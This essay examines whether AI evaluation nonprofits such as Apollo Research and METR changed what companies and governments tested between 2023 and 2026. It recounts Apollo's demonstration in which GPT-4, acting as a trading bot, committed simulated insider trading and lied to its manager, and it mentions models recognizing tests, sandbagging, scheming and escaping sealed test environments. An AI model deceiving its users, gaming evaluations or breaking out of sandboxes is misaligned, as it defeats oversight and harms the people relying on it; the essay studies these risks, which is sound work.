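Suppose a nonprofit publishes a test for deception in June 2024. If no one else would ever have built such a test, it exists only because of the nonprofit. If a company would have published an equally good test in June 2025, the nonprofit brought it forward by a year, which matters a lot if developers release dangerous models during that year and very little otherwise. But if the nonprofit's lead engineer had turned down a job at a government institute, where she would have finished the same test in May 2024, then the nonprofit displaced the institute's work and delayed the test by a month.

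A group can also improve work that others were going to do anyway. A company that always meant to test its models might test them for more dangers because outsiders had shown how to do so.

### The official teams of 2023 and 2024

Google DeepMind had started evaluation work before Apollo Research launched, with the manipulation project that Shevlane and colleagues mentioned. Mary Phuong led that project, and in March 2024 she and her colleagues published a wider set of dangerous-capability evaluations. Later that year, Google DeepMind (2024) described a Frontier Safety team, whose job included building and running such tests, and a separate team for alignment research. The two teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. A reply to a reader of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* gave their combined size as 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted, and only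 some of these people were evaluators.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 (AGORA, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*). The policy sorted models into safety levels by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic placed the models it had at the time at level 2, while level 3 would cover models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low level of autonomous ability. Each higher level required stricter precautions, and Anthropic acknowledged that it would have to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety measures. The company therefore needed to test its models regularly to know which level they had reached.

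OpenAI followed in October with a team called Preparedness, led by the computer scientist Aleksander Madry. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* lists the team's four main subjects: personalized persuasion; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and autonomous replication and adaptation.

The British government's plans for AI shifted toward safety research during 2023. On 24 April it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, to be spent on AI infrastructure and public service procurement. The announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, discussed safety and reliability largely as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public, and did not mention tests for dangerous capabilities. On 18 June the government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the Taskforce. The second announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth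 to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a key focus for the months before an international summit and reported that AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models.

Hogarth built the team quickly. When he arrived, the department responsible for AI had one researcher with experience of frontier models. In November the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, and a few months later it had more than 30 technical researchers.

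The £100 million is several times Gavin's estimate of $20 million for capability evaluations outside new government programs, but much of it may have been for things other than testing. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government cited the sum to show that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country. The government had originally promised the money for infrastructure and procurement, and it gave no separate figure for testing. When the institute opened, the department kept part of the Taskforce's mission, finding uses for AI in public services.

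The American government announced its own institute on 1 November. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would lead government work on AI safety, particularly the evaluation of the most advanced models. The department set up and staffed the institute over the following year. On 2 November, governments and leading AI companies at the British summit agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models.

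So many official teams started within a few months that someone would probably have tested for dangerous capabilities even without nonprofits. But any official team that depended on a nonprofit for its methods or staff is poor evidence for this.

### How far nonprofits shaped the official teams

The clearest evidence of influence is at Anthropic. When the company announced its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it thanked ARC Evals, called the group's expertise "instrumental" in the design of its evaluation procedures, and credited the group with originating the broader framework behind the policy. In the policy, Anthropic wrote that its commitments were in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. A week later, ARC Evals explained the framework in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wanted adoption of such a policy to be a reliable sign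 that a company would notice when further scaling had become too dangerous, and would react. It also wanted outsiders to have opportunities to criticize how the company carried out its promises.

The evidence is less direct for OpenAI. One of its Preparedness team's four subjects was "autonomous replication and adaptation", the phrase the British Taskforce also used for what ARC Evals tested. OpenAI planned a policy that would link test results to protective measures, much as ARC Evals had proposed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* acknowledged other organizations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, so ARC Evals' ideas may have reached OpenAI partly through its competitor Anthropic.

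OpenAI and Anthropic were also under political pressure to act. In July 2023 they made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House, and Anthropic noted that its current safety measures overlapped significantly with them. OpenAI presented its new team as part of its contribution to the British summit. This pressure might have produced some kind of testing policy by the end of 2023 even if ARC Evals had never existed. The policies would probably have included less about autonomous replication, ARC Evals' specialty.

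In Britain, the government drew on nonprofits for people as well as ideas. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named ARC Evals among its first partners and planned to work with it before the summit to assess risks "just beyond the frontier". Other partners included the nonprofits RAND, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and the security firm Trail of Bits. The Taskforce had also hired researchers with experience at Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as well as at DeepMind and Microsoft.

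Four of the people who wrote "Model evaluation for extreme risks" in May were working with or advising the Taskforce by the end of October. Paul Christiano of ARC and the academic Yoshua Bengio sat on its advisory board. Divya Siddarth of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project was to join on secondment. Jade Leung left OpenAI for the Taskforce and later became the institute's chief technology officer. Only two of the four came from nonprofits, so company staff and academics could have brought many of the same ideas into government.

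Nearly all of this evidence concerns ARC Evals and other groups that existed before the 2023 wave. It supports the claim that early nonprofits changed what companies and governments did, but it can't show that the groups founded in 2023 did too. The best-documented case for those newer groups is Apollo Research's work for the British summit.

### The trading bot at the AI Safety Summit

Apollo joined the Taskforce's partners in October 2023 to work on the risk of people losing control of AI systems. The Taskforce was preparing ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of control and unpredictable progress for the first day of the summit at Bletchley Park. Apollo built a demonstration in which GPT-4 committed a crime and lied about it.

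Hogg (2023) described the setup in the Fortune article *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users*. GPT-4 played Alpha, an automated investment manager at a fictional firm, WhiteStone. Alpha received a message that the firm had been struggling for several quarters and badly needed a turnaround. In another message, it received advance news of a merger that would push up a company's share price, along with a warning that management would not be happy if it traded on such information. Alpha reasoned that a trade would be too risky and decided against it.

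The person writing the messages then increased the pressure, saying that the merger announcement was only hours away, that a downturn in the industry could finish WhiteStone, and that everyone was counting on Alpha. The model reasoned that the risk of doing nothing seemed greater than the risk of insider trading, and it bought the shares. It told its manager, Amy, that it had relied on market information and internal discussion. When she asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it lied.

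Nobody had told GPT-4 to lie, and all the trades were simulated. According to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, Apollo's researchers saw the same behavior consistently when they repeated the test. Marius Hobbhahn said his team had to search a little for a scenario that produced it, and that models would not act this way in most situations. He didn't think the model was plotting, and called the behavior "more of an accident".

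The demonstration is good evidence that GPT-4 would deceive the people it worked for under some conditions, but it doesn't show how common those conditions are, because the researchers chose the scenario because it worked. Even so, the published propensity work of 2022 had lacked this kind of test.

It's harder to show that the demonstration changed policy. The government told Parliament that the Taskforce's demonstrations had informed people at the summit about the risks. The Prime Minister had announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, several days before the summit opened, so the demonstration cannot have caused that decision. It may have influenced later ones. Apollo Research (2024) reported that the institute later hired it to build deception evaluations, and that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had referred to the work in a speech. But Apollo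 was already a partner before the summit and might have won the contract anyway.

OpenAI seems to have learned little from the demonstration. Apollo shared the findings with the company, and Hobbhahn thought they were "not a huge update" for OpenAI. On his account, the demonstration was valuable because it let ministers and the public see something that OpenAI already half expected. OpenAI could have built a similar scenario itself, but it had much less reason to show one to politicians.

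### What official teams could not replace

The Taskforce argued that without neutral testers, companies would be "marking their own homework". When the government founded the institute, it noted that companies ran most evaluations of the strongest models internally, where outsiders could not verify the results. These are good reasons to want testers outside the companies, but a government can employ those testers itself. The institute also had an advantage no nonprofit could match, because some tests for national security risks require secret knowledge.

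A nonprofit is still more independent than a government institute in some ways. Ministers control the institute's budget, and they made its funding for the rest of the decade conditional on a continuing need. The institute also planned to share its results "as appropriate", which let it keep some of them private. A nonprofit that has signed no agreement with a company can publish what it likes, though nonprofits don't always use that freedom. Apollo kept its interpretability research to itself for six months because it feared that publishing might help others build more powerful models. It later said that the loss of feedback was a bigger drawback than it had expected.

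Freedom to choose what to study may have mattered more than independence or publication. Deception was not among the four subjects OpenAI listed for its Preparedness team, and Anthropic's description of level 3 was about misuse and autonomy. Apollo could make deception its main subject whether or not a product team or a minister needed the results. Without Apollo, some of this work probably would not have been done, or would have been done later. But the companies were not ignoring deception, since employees of all three had helped write the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, which listed it as a dangerous capability. The British institute also included it in its plans from the start.

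Against this, Alfour points out that evaluators depend on companies for access to unreleased models. Apollo avoided the problem at the summit by using a publicly available version of GPT-4. That was enough to warn politicians about a model already in use, but it came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release it. Apollo needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the company's fine-tuning service before its launch. It also advised a company on the section of its Responsible Scaling Policy about deceptive models. Such advice can improve a policy, but a group that has helped write a company's rules is in a weaker position to judge them later.

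Governments depended on the companies too. The British institute acknowledged that its research would rely on access to frontier models. The companies had promised that access in June, but at the end of October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) was still working with them to secure it. Still, a prime minister can get promises from several companies at once, which a nonprofit with a staff of seven could hardly have done. So the case for nonprofits is weakest for tests that need early access to many models, and strongest for tests that nobody else has thought to run on public models.

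### Competition for the same researchers

Displacement is most likely where people with the right skills are scarce. Hogarth reported that the Taskforce's hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join the government, because it could not match what AI companies paid. Apollo grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, but it lost some people to industry because it could not offer enough money or make firm offers quickly enough.

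Some of Apollo's staff might have worked for the government if Apollo had not existed. If five of the 15 had joined the AI Safety Institute, its technical staff of more than 30 would have been about a sixth larger. Missing out on them would be a real loss to the institute, but by joining it the researchers would have lost the chance to build a team around a single subject. And if Hobbhahn was right in September 2023 that AI safety had far more capable people than jobs, the institute could have filled many of its junior posts from the same pool. Apollo's hiring would then have hurt the institute mainly by taking senior researchers, who were scarce everywhere.

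People also moved from nonprofits to government. When a researcher trains at Redwood and then joins the Taskforce, the nonprofit has helped staff the government's team. The published reports name only a few such people, so we can't tell whether nonprofits supplied the government with more evaluators than they took from it.

### What a founder could have foreseen in early 2023

The founders of Apollo Research had to decide before that autumn's announcements, but they had good evidence that companies were interested. OpenAI had let ARC Evals test GPT-4 before its release, and Karnofsky had reported in February that some companies wanted safety standards based on evaluations. That same month, Jade Leung helped organize a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations, whose participants Shevlane and colleagues later thanked in their paper. A well-connected founder could have predicted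 that several leading companies would run more of their own tests within a year or two.

The British institute was much harder to foresee. In April, ministers described the Taskforce mainly as a way to build Britain's AI capabilities and get public services to use them. They announced its shift towards safety research on 18 June, 20 days after Apollo launched. When people were deciding that spring whether to enter the field, the government had not yet announced its plan to test frontier models.

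A reasonable founder would also have allowed for the chance that government teams would arrive. Suppose a founder expects to work for five years and sees an even chance that a government team will do the same work from the start of the second year. The nonprofit can then expect, on average, three years in which nobody else is doing its work, made up of the first year and half of the remaining four. That could easily justify starting. The case looks much weaker for someone who founds a similar group in 2024, after the government team has opened.

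In hindsight, a new nonprofit in 2023 probably brought general capability testing forward by only months, or a year or two at most. The British institute was testing unreleased models within about eight months of Apollo's launch, and companies had published their own plans even sooner. Apollo's work on deception is harder to discount this way, because the British institute hired Apollo to build deception evaluations. Some of what looks like the government filling the gap was therefore Apollo's work, funded by the government.

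### Records that would help settle the question

Published announcements show when a team started but not what its founders would have done without outside help. The most useful British records would be officials' advice to ministers between April and June 2023. The nonprofits had little influence on the decision if officials had already proposed, in a paper from early May, testing for deception and autonomous replication with government staff, but a large influence if officials first raised those subjects after meeting ARC Evals. The institute's contract files might also show whether anyone else could have built the deception evaluations, and how long the institute expected to take to build them itself.

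Dated drafts would be the most useful evidence about the companies. Anthropic's earliest drafts of its Responsible Scaling Policy could show which tests it had planned before it consulted ARC Evals. Hiring plans from early 2023 could show whether OpenAI already intended to create a team like Preparedness, and for what purpose.

Interviews with Hogarth, Leung, Madry and the early staff could fill in the rest, though people tend to give their partners generous credit and may not remember what they would have done otherwise. The best questions would be about checkable facts, such as which other job offers Apollo's first employees had when they accepted, or which risks the Taskforce dropped from its plans because it could not find anyone to study them.

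## When additional groups stopped adding much

Each new evaluation group after 2023 joined a busier field than the one before, so it was more likely to repeat others' work. But models were also improving, which left more to test. An extra group in 2024 or 2026 could therefore have added more or less than Apollo Research did in 2023, depending on which change was faster and whether a shortage of groups was holding the work back.

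### Two illustrations of diminishing returns

Nobody has measured how the value of evaluation work changes as more people do it. The two models below use invented assumptions, but they help illustrate what someone has to believe to think that later groups added little.

In one model, returns are logarithmic, so every 1% increase in staff is worth the same amount. Adding seven people to a field of 13 is worth ln(20/13), or 0.43, while adding seven to a field of 100 is worth ln(107/100), or 0.07. The units are arbitrary, but seven people are worth about six times as much in the smaller field. (Apollo started with seven people, and ARC Evals had about 13 in late 2023.) To make as much difference to the field of 100, a founder would have to add 54 people.

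This calculation assumes that testing stays equally important. If testing had become more than about 6.4 times as important by the time the field reached 100 people, the later seven would add more than the earlier seven.

In the other model, several teams test an AI system that has a hidden flaw, such as a readiness to attack computers outside its assignment. Each team has a 30% chance of finding the flaw. A second team helps only if the first has missed it, which happens 70% of the time, so the second team raises the chance of detection by 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percentage points. The third team adds 14.7 points and the seventh adds 3.5. Together, seven teams find the flaw 92% of the time.

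These figures hold only if the teams' mistakes are independent. If half of all flaws lie in a blind spot that every team shares, each figure halves. The second team then adds 10.5 points, the seventh adds fewer than two, and no number of similar teams can find more than half of the flaws. An eighth team of the same kind would add about one point, while one with a new method that found 30% of the flaws in the blind spot and nothing else would add 15.

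Different groups' tests may share a large blind spot. The forum post *The limits of black box evaluations* says that by far the most common tests are "black-box" tests, in which testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. A model that behaved well whenever it recognized a test could pass all of these.

A few percentage points may still be worth paying for. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of a flaw that would do $1 billion of damage, and the developer would fix any flaw that testers reported, the seventh team is worth about $3.5 million without the blind spot and $1.8 million with it. A team that cost $2.5 million would therefore be worth hiring only without the blind spot.

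The calculation also assumes that all seven teams are looking for the same flaw. Most of the private groups had different specialties by 2026, so the seventh group to open might have been the first or second to study its subject.

### Headcounts after 2023

Gavin's survey estimated that about 63 full-time staff worked on capability evaluations in late 2023. A year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated more than 100 for evaluations and 10 to 50 for red-teaming, which the earlier survey had listed with only a question mark. The reviewers warned that "activity is not the same as progress". They spent about an hour on each entry and used only public information.

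The research group Arb Research produced the 2025 edition, which divided evaluation into a dozen kinds of work:

| Kind of evaluation | Estimated full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities and tendencies in general | 100+ |
| Red-teaming | 100+ |
| Deception | 30–80 |
| Situational awareness, including whether a model knows it is in a test | 30–70 |
| Scheming | 30–60 |
| Other tendencies, such as resistance to shutdown | 20–50 |
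| Autonomy on long tasks | 10–50 |
| Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test | 10–50 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 10–50 |
| Progress toward human-level general ability | 10–50 |
| Self-replication | 10–20 |
| Hiding secret messages in ordinary text | 1–10 |

The low ends of these ranges add up to 361, but that is not an estimate of how many evaluators there were, because many people do more than one kind of work. For instance, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind appears under general capabilities, scheming and situational awareness, and METR appears under general capabilities and autonomy.

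Arb Research did not cover security and left out most work on misuse and on general capabilities, so its figures probably also omit many people who test AI models for hacking skills, and possibly some who test whether models can help with weapons. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, twice as long as in 2024, but still relied on public information.

The changing categories make it hard to follow growth from year to year. The main evaluation entry is "100+" in both 2024 and 2025, so the field could have stopped growing or tripled. Evaluation probably grew by more than half between late 2023 and late 2024. In the logarithmic model, that growth reduces the value of seven recruits from 0.11 to 0.07 or less.

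The new categories also suggest that propensity work had grown. In 2023 Gavin counted tests for misalignment together with capability tests. By 2025 scheming, deception and sandbagging each had enough people for a separate entry. A group founded in 2025 to study deception entered a much busier specialty than Apollo had in 2023.

There is no careful count of organizations. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, put the number at a few dozen worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Fathom campaigns for laws that would give such organizations an official role.

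### Whether the need grew faster

In November 2024, when the field had perhaps 100 people, Apollo Research argued in *The Evals Gap* that the field was falling further behind. It defined the gap as the difference between the tests needed for rigorous safety claims and the tests that existed.

Apollo noted that companies and governments had tied major decisions to evaluations that nobody had finished building. The EU AI Act, for example, applied extra rules to models with "high impact capabilities", but officials had not yet specified which capabilities counted. Anthropic was still working out which capabilities would require its level 4 safeguards, so its tests for them could not yet be complete.

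Apollo thought the tests that did exist were only spot checks. It based this partly on conversations with developers, government institutes and other evaluators, who broadly agreed that each risk area had far fewer tests than it needed. Apollo acknowledged that it had not interviewed them systematically.

Good tests were also slow to build. A small team could spend several months on one set, and the work could grow after publication. Many of the 2,294 programming problems in SWE-bench, for example, turned out to be unclear or impossible to solve, so a corrected version required skilled engineers to check each problem by hand.

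Apollo expected the gap to widen for three reasons:

- **Range.** A more capable model can do more things, so there are more things to test.
- **Complexity.** Testers could once rely mostly on written questions, but models that use tools need realistic tasks to carry out.
- **Stakes.** A worrying result could come to delay a release worth billions of dollars, which would give companies a reason to attack any weakness in the test.

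Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it built evaluations and asked funders to support people doing such work outside companies. Many of the people it had spoken to also worked on evaluations and would have benefited from more funding.

Readers on LessWrong raised other doubts. One asked why Apollo was sure that effective evaluations could exist even in principle. Another did not understand what the "requirements" line on Apollo's graph meant. If it meant proof that a model could not do something, however cleverly people later tried to bring the ability out, no set of black-box tests would be enough.

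A reply defending the post agreed that such proof was out of reach. It proposed that testers make forecasts instead, such as estimates of what a model could probably do if someone spent $1 million on elicitation over the next four years. If the top of the likely range was too high, the developer would treat the model as dangerous. A commenter who had recently done a work trial at METR thought that even a failed attempt at such forecasts would be useful, because it would show that AI development needed more caution.

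The question about the graph is the hardest one for Apollo to answer, because Apollo never defined how much testing would be enough. The argument that there is a gap is stronger when it is based on a particular test that has stopped working.

METR provided such a case in 2026. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In May 2026 METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that none was longer than 30 hours.

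A test cannot show the upper limit of a model's ability if the model can do some of the hardest tasks in it. This was already a problem with Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for that model was 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours.

METR could build longer tasks, but they are expensive because it pays skilled people to attempt each task to find out how long it takes. Three attempts at a four-minute task take 12 minutes, while three attempts at a 100-hour task would take more than seven working weeks. GPT-4's time horizon in 2023 was about four minutes, and by early 2026 models' time horizons were 180 times as long.

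This shows that evaluations go out of date, which both of the simple models above leave out, but it does not mean that the field needed 180 times as many people. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the long-run trend is for time horizons to double about every seven months. On that trend, tasks twice as long as today's best AI model can handle would be too easy within a year. Some people in a growing field are therefore replacing old tests, so the total headcount overstates how much new ground they can cover.

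Apollo's argument supports spending more on building tests, but not necessarily having more organizations build them. Apollo estimated that running tests often took only about 10% of the total effort. It recommended funding outside groups, but also expanding teams at companies and government institutes and researching how to design good tests cheaply.

### Staff and money

By 2026, money was no longer the main limit on METR, the best-known evaluator. Its commitments of around $71 million were more than three times what Gavin had estimated for the whole field in 2023, though they may cover several years. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Barnes told Business Insider that METR's problem was a shortage of talent, not money.

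METR had about 13 people in late 2023. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* put its staff at 30 in April 2026, and it then grew to around 35. Barnes was recruiting, as she had been when she described a shortage in 2023, but METR was also offering salaries of up to $503,000, which suggests it really was struggling to find the people it wanted. Smaller groups may still have been short of money.

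If a shortage of experienced researchers limits evaluation work, a new group adds little unless it attracts people existing groups could not have hired. SecureBio probably did this, since a virologist would have had little reason to join a team that tests software skills. A second group working on autonomy would have had to recruit many of its senior staff from the same small pool as METR.

The pool of qualified evaluators is even smaller if they must be independent of the AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and the British government's AI evaluations, told NPR that people with enough expertise would probably have had contact with the companies.

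The shortage of staff left gaps in testing. METR said that it had limited capacity and could not promise to test every important model. In the spring of 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Another group could not have run the missing tests on its own, because about 85% of METR's tasks are private. Developers might train their models on the tasks if they were public, so METR has to run them itself or share them with a group it trusts.

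### Time and access

METR's testing procedure takes at least one to two weeks, which helps explain why evaluators want more time. Staff first connect the model to software that lets it use tools, and learn how it behaves. They then try different arrangements on a small set of practice tasks before running each of the main tasks six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but staff often have to restart some because equipment fails or a task needs fixing. Finally, several people check suspicious runs for cheating.

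This is far more testing than ARC Evals could do in 2023, when people had to supervise 48 individual attempts. But companies sometimes allow too little time for it. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and then got only four, as NPR reported. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

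Dave Kasten of Palisade said outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and he expected the problem to get worse. Evaluators have a reason to ask for more time, but SecureBio's figures come from a published disclosure.

Extra groups are a poor solution to short deadlines. A second biology group with the same four days could ask different questions, but neither group could do a study that takes 20 days. Extra staff could speed up the checking at the end of METR's process, but they could not shorten the time it takes to get to know an unfamiliar model.

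More groups might even weaken the evaluators' position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. One can infer from his remark that if one group refuses to work in four days, a company with dozens to choose from can ask another. Evaluators can resist such pressure by acting together, as some have tried to do through AEF-1 and an open letter. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the letter, in which a group of evaluators opposed giving embedded roles to firms that do other significant business with the same companies.

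Better access does not solve every problem. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models were becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research was more optimistic about what tests could still show. He thought there was fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal.

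Running the tests safely had also become harder. Tom's Guide reports that models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and got into outside organizations' systems.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. What happened next is the best available test of whether limited access had been holding evaluators back.

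Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already had a joint business. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. SecureBio received less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

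METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez describes the result in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

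This mattered because Anthropic had promised stronger precautions by the time its AI was helping it make two years of progress in one. In August the company had said it did not believe it had reached that point. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to METR, thought Anthropic seemed to have reached it already.

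METR's evidence included test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. METR learned this during 11 weeks inside a company. Adding more outside groups to test public models could not have revealed it.

But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, which only another team with similar access could check. A second group would be very valuable here.

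OpenAI's arrangements were more limited. On 16 November it signed agreements with four groups, described by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success.
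- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** is studying the internal workings of models during training.

The four assignments barely overlap, so the fourth group added mostly new work. However, Mowshowitz argued that the access fell well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot use OpenAI's internal messaging system and can talk only to certain people. None of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and wondered why they needed to, given what Altman had promised.

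If companies do let outside evaluators in, the shortage of staff will matter more. The six people METR had at Anthropic were about a sixth of METR's staff. In September, six companies signed the White House document that promised work with independent evaluators. If each company took in four teams of six, they would need 144 evaluators, about four times METR's staff. There may not be that many qualified people outside the companies, and new organizations could help by training more.

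### Three possible turning points

People who think that new groups stopped adding much could choose several dates, depending on what they measure.

| Turning point | Measure that supports it | Tests it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Staff compared with other AI safety research, and plans for official teams | Basic tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Late 2024 | More than 100 full-time staff, and government institutes testing unreleased models | Standard question sets and short hacking or software tasks |
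| Not by December 2026 | Testing compared with the need for it | Very long tasks, models that recognize tests, and investigations inside companies |

The argument that additional groups stopped adding much in late 2023 is that evaluation was already one of the larger specialties in AI safety, and Anthropic, OpenAI and two governments had announced plans to do more. A founder who wanted to run basic capability tests could see that others were about to do the same. But these were still only plans, and a skilled new team could still have improved easily on ARC Evals' 48 attempts.

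Late 2024 is a more convincing date for standard capability tests. By then, two government institutes, several company teams and a number of specialists were already giving models biology questions or short hacking challenges. A new group could still have caught some of their mistakes, as the conflicting results on o1 show. But better tests, or more attempts at each task, would have done as much to settle those conflicts as another organization.

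At the end of 2026, additional groups could still contribute much to tests of very long tasks. METR's set of tasks, the best known, had become too easy, and METR had too few staff to test every major model. A group that could build reliable tasks lasting several weeks would have added a lot, provided it did not hire its staff away from METR.

It is harder to say when additional groups working on propensity tests stopped adding much. Few groups were giving models realistic opportunities to deceive in 2023, but dozens of people were studying deception by 2025, so another team building similar scenarios probably added much less than Apollo had. However, a team that found a way to test models without the models noticing, or to read their intentions from their internal workings, would have been as valuable in December 2026 as at any earlier time.
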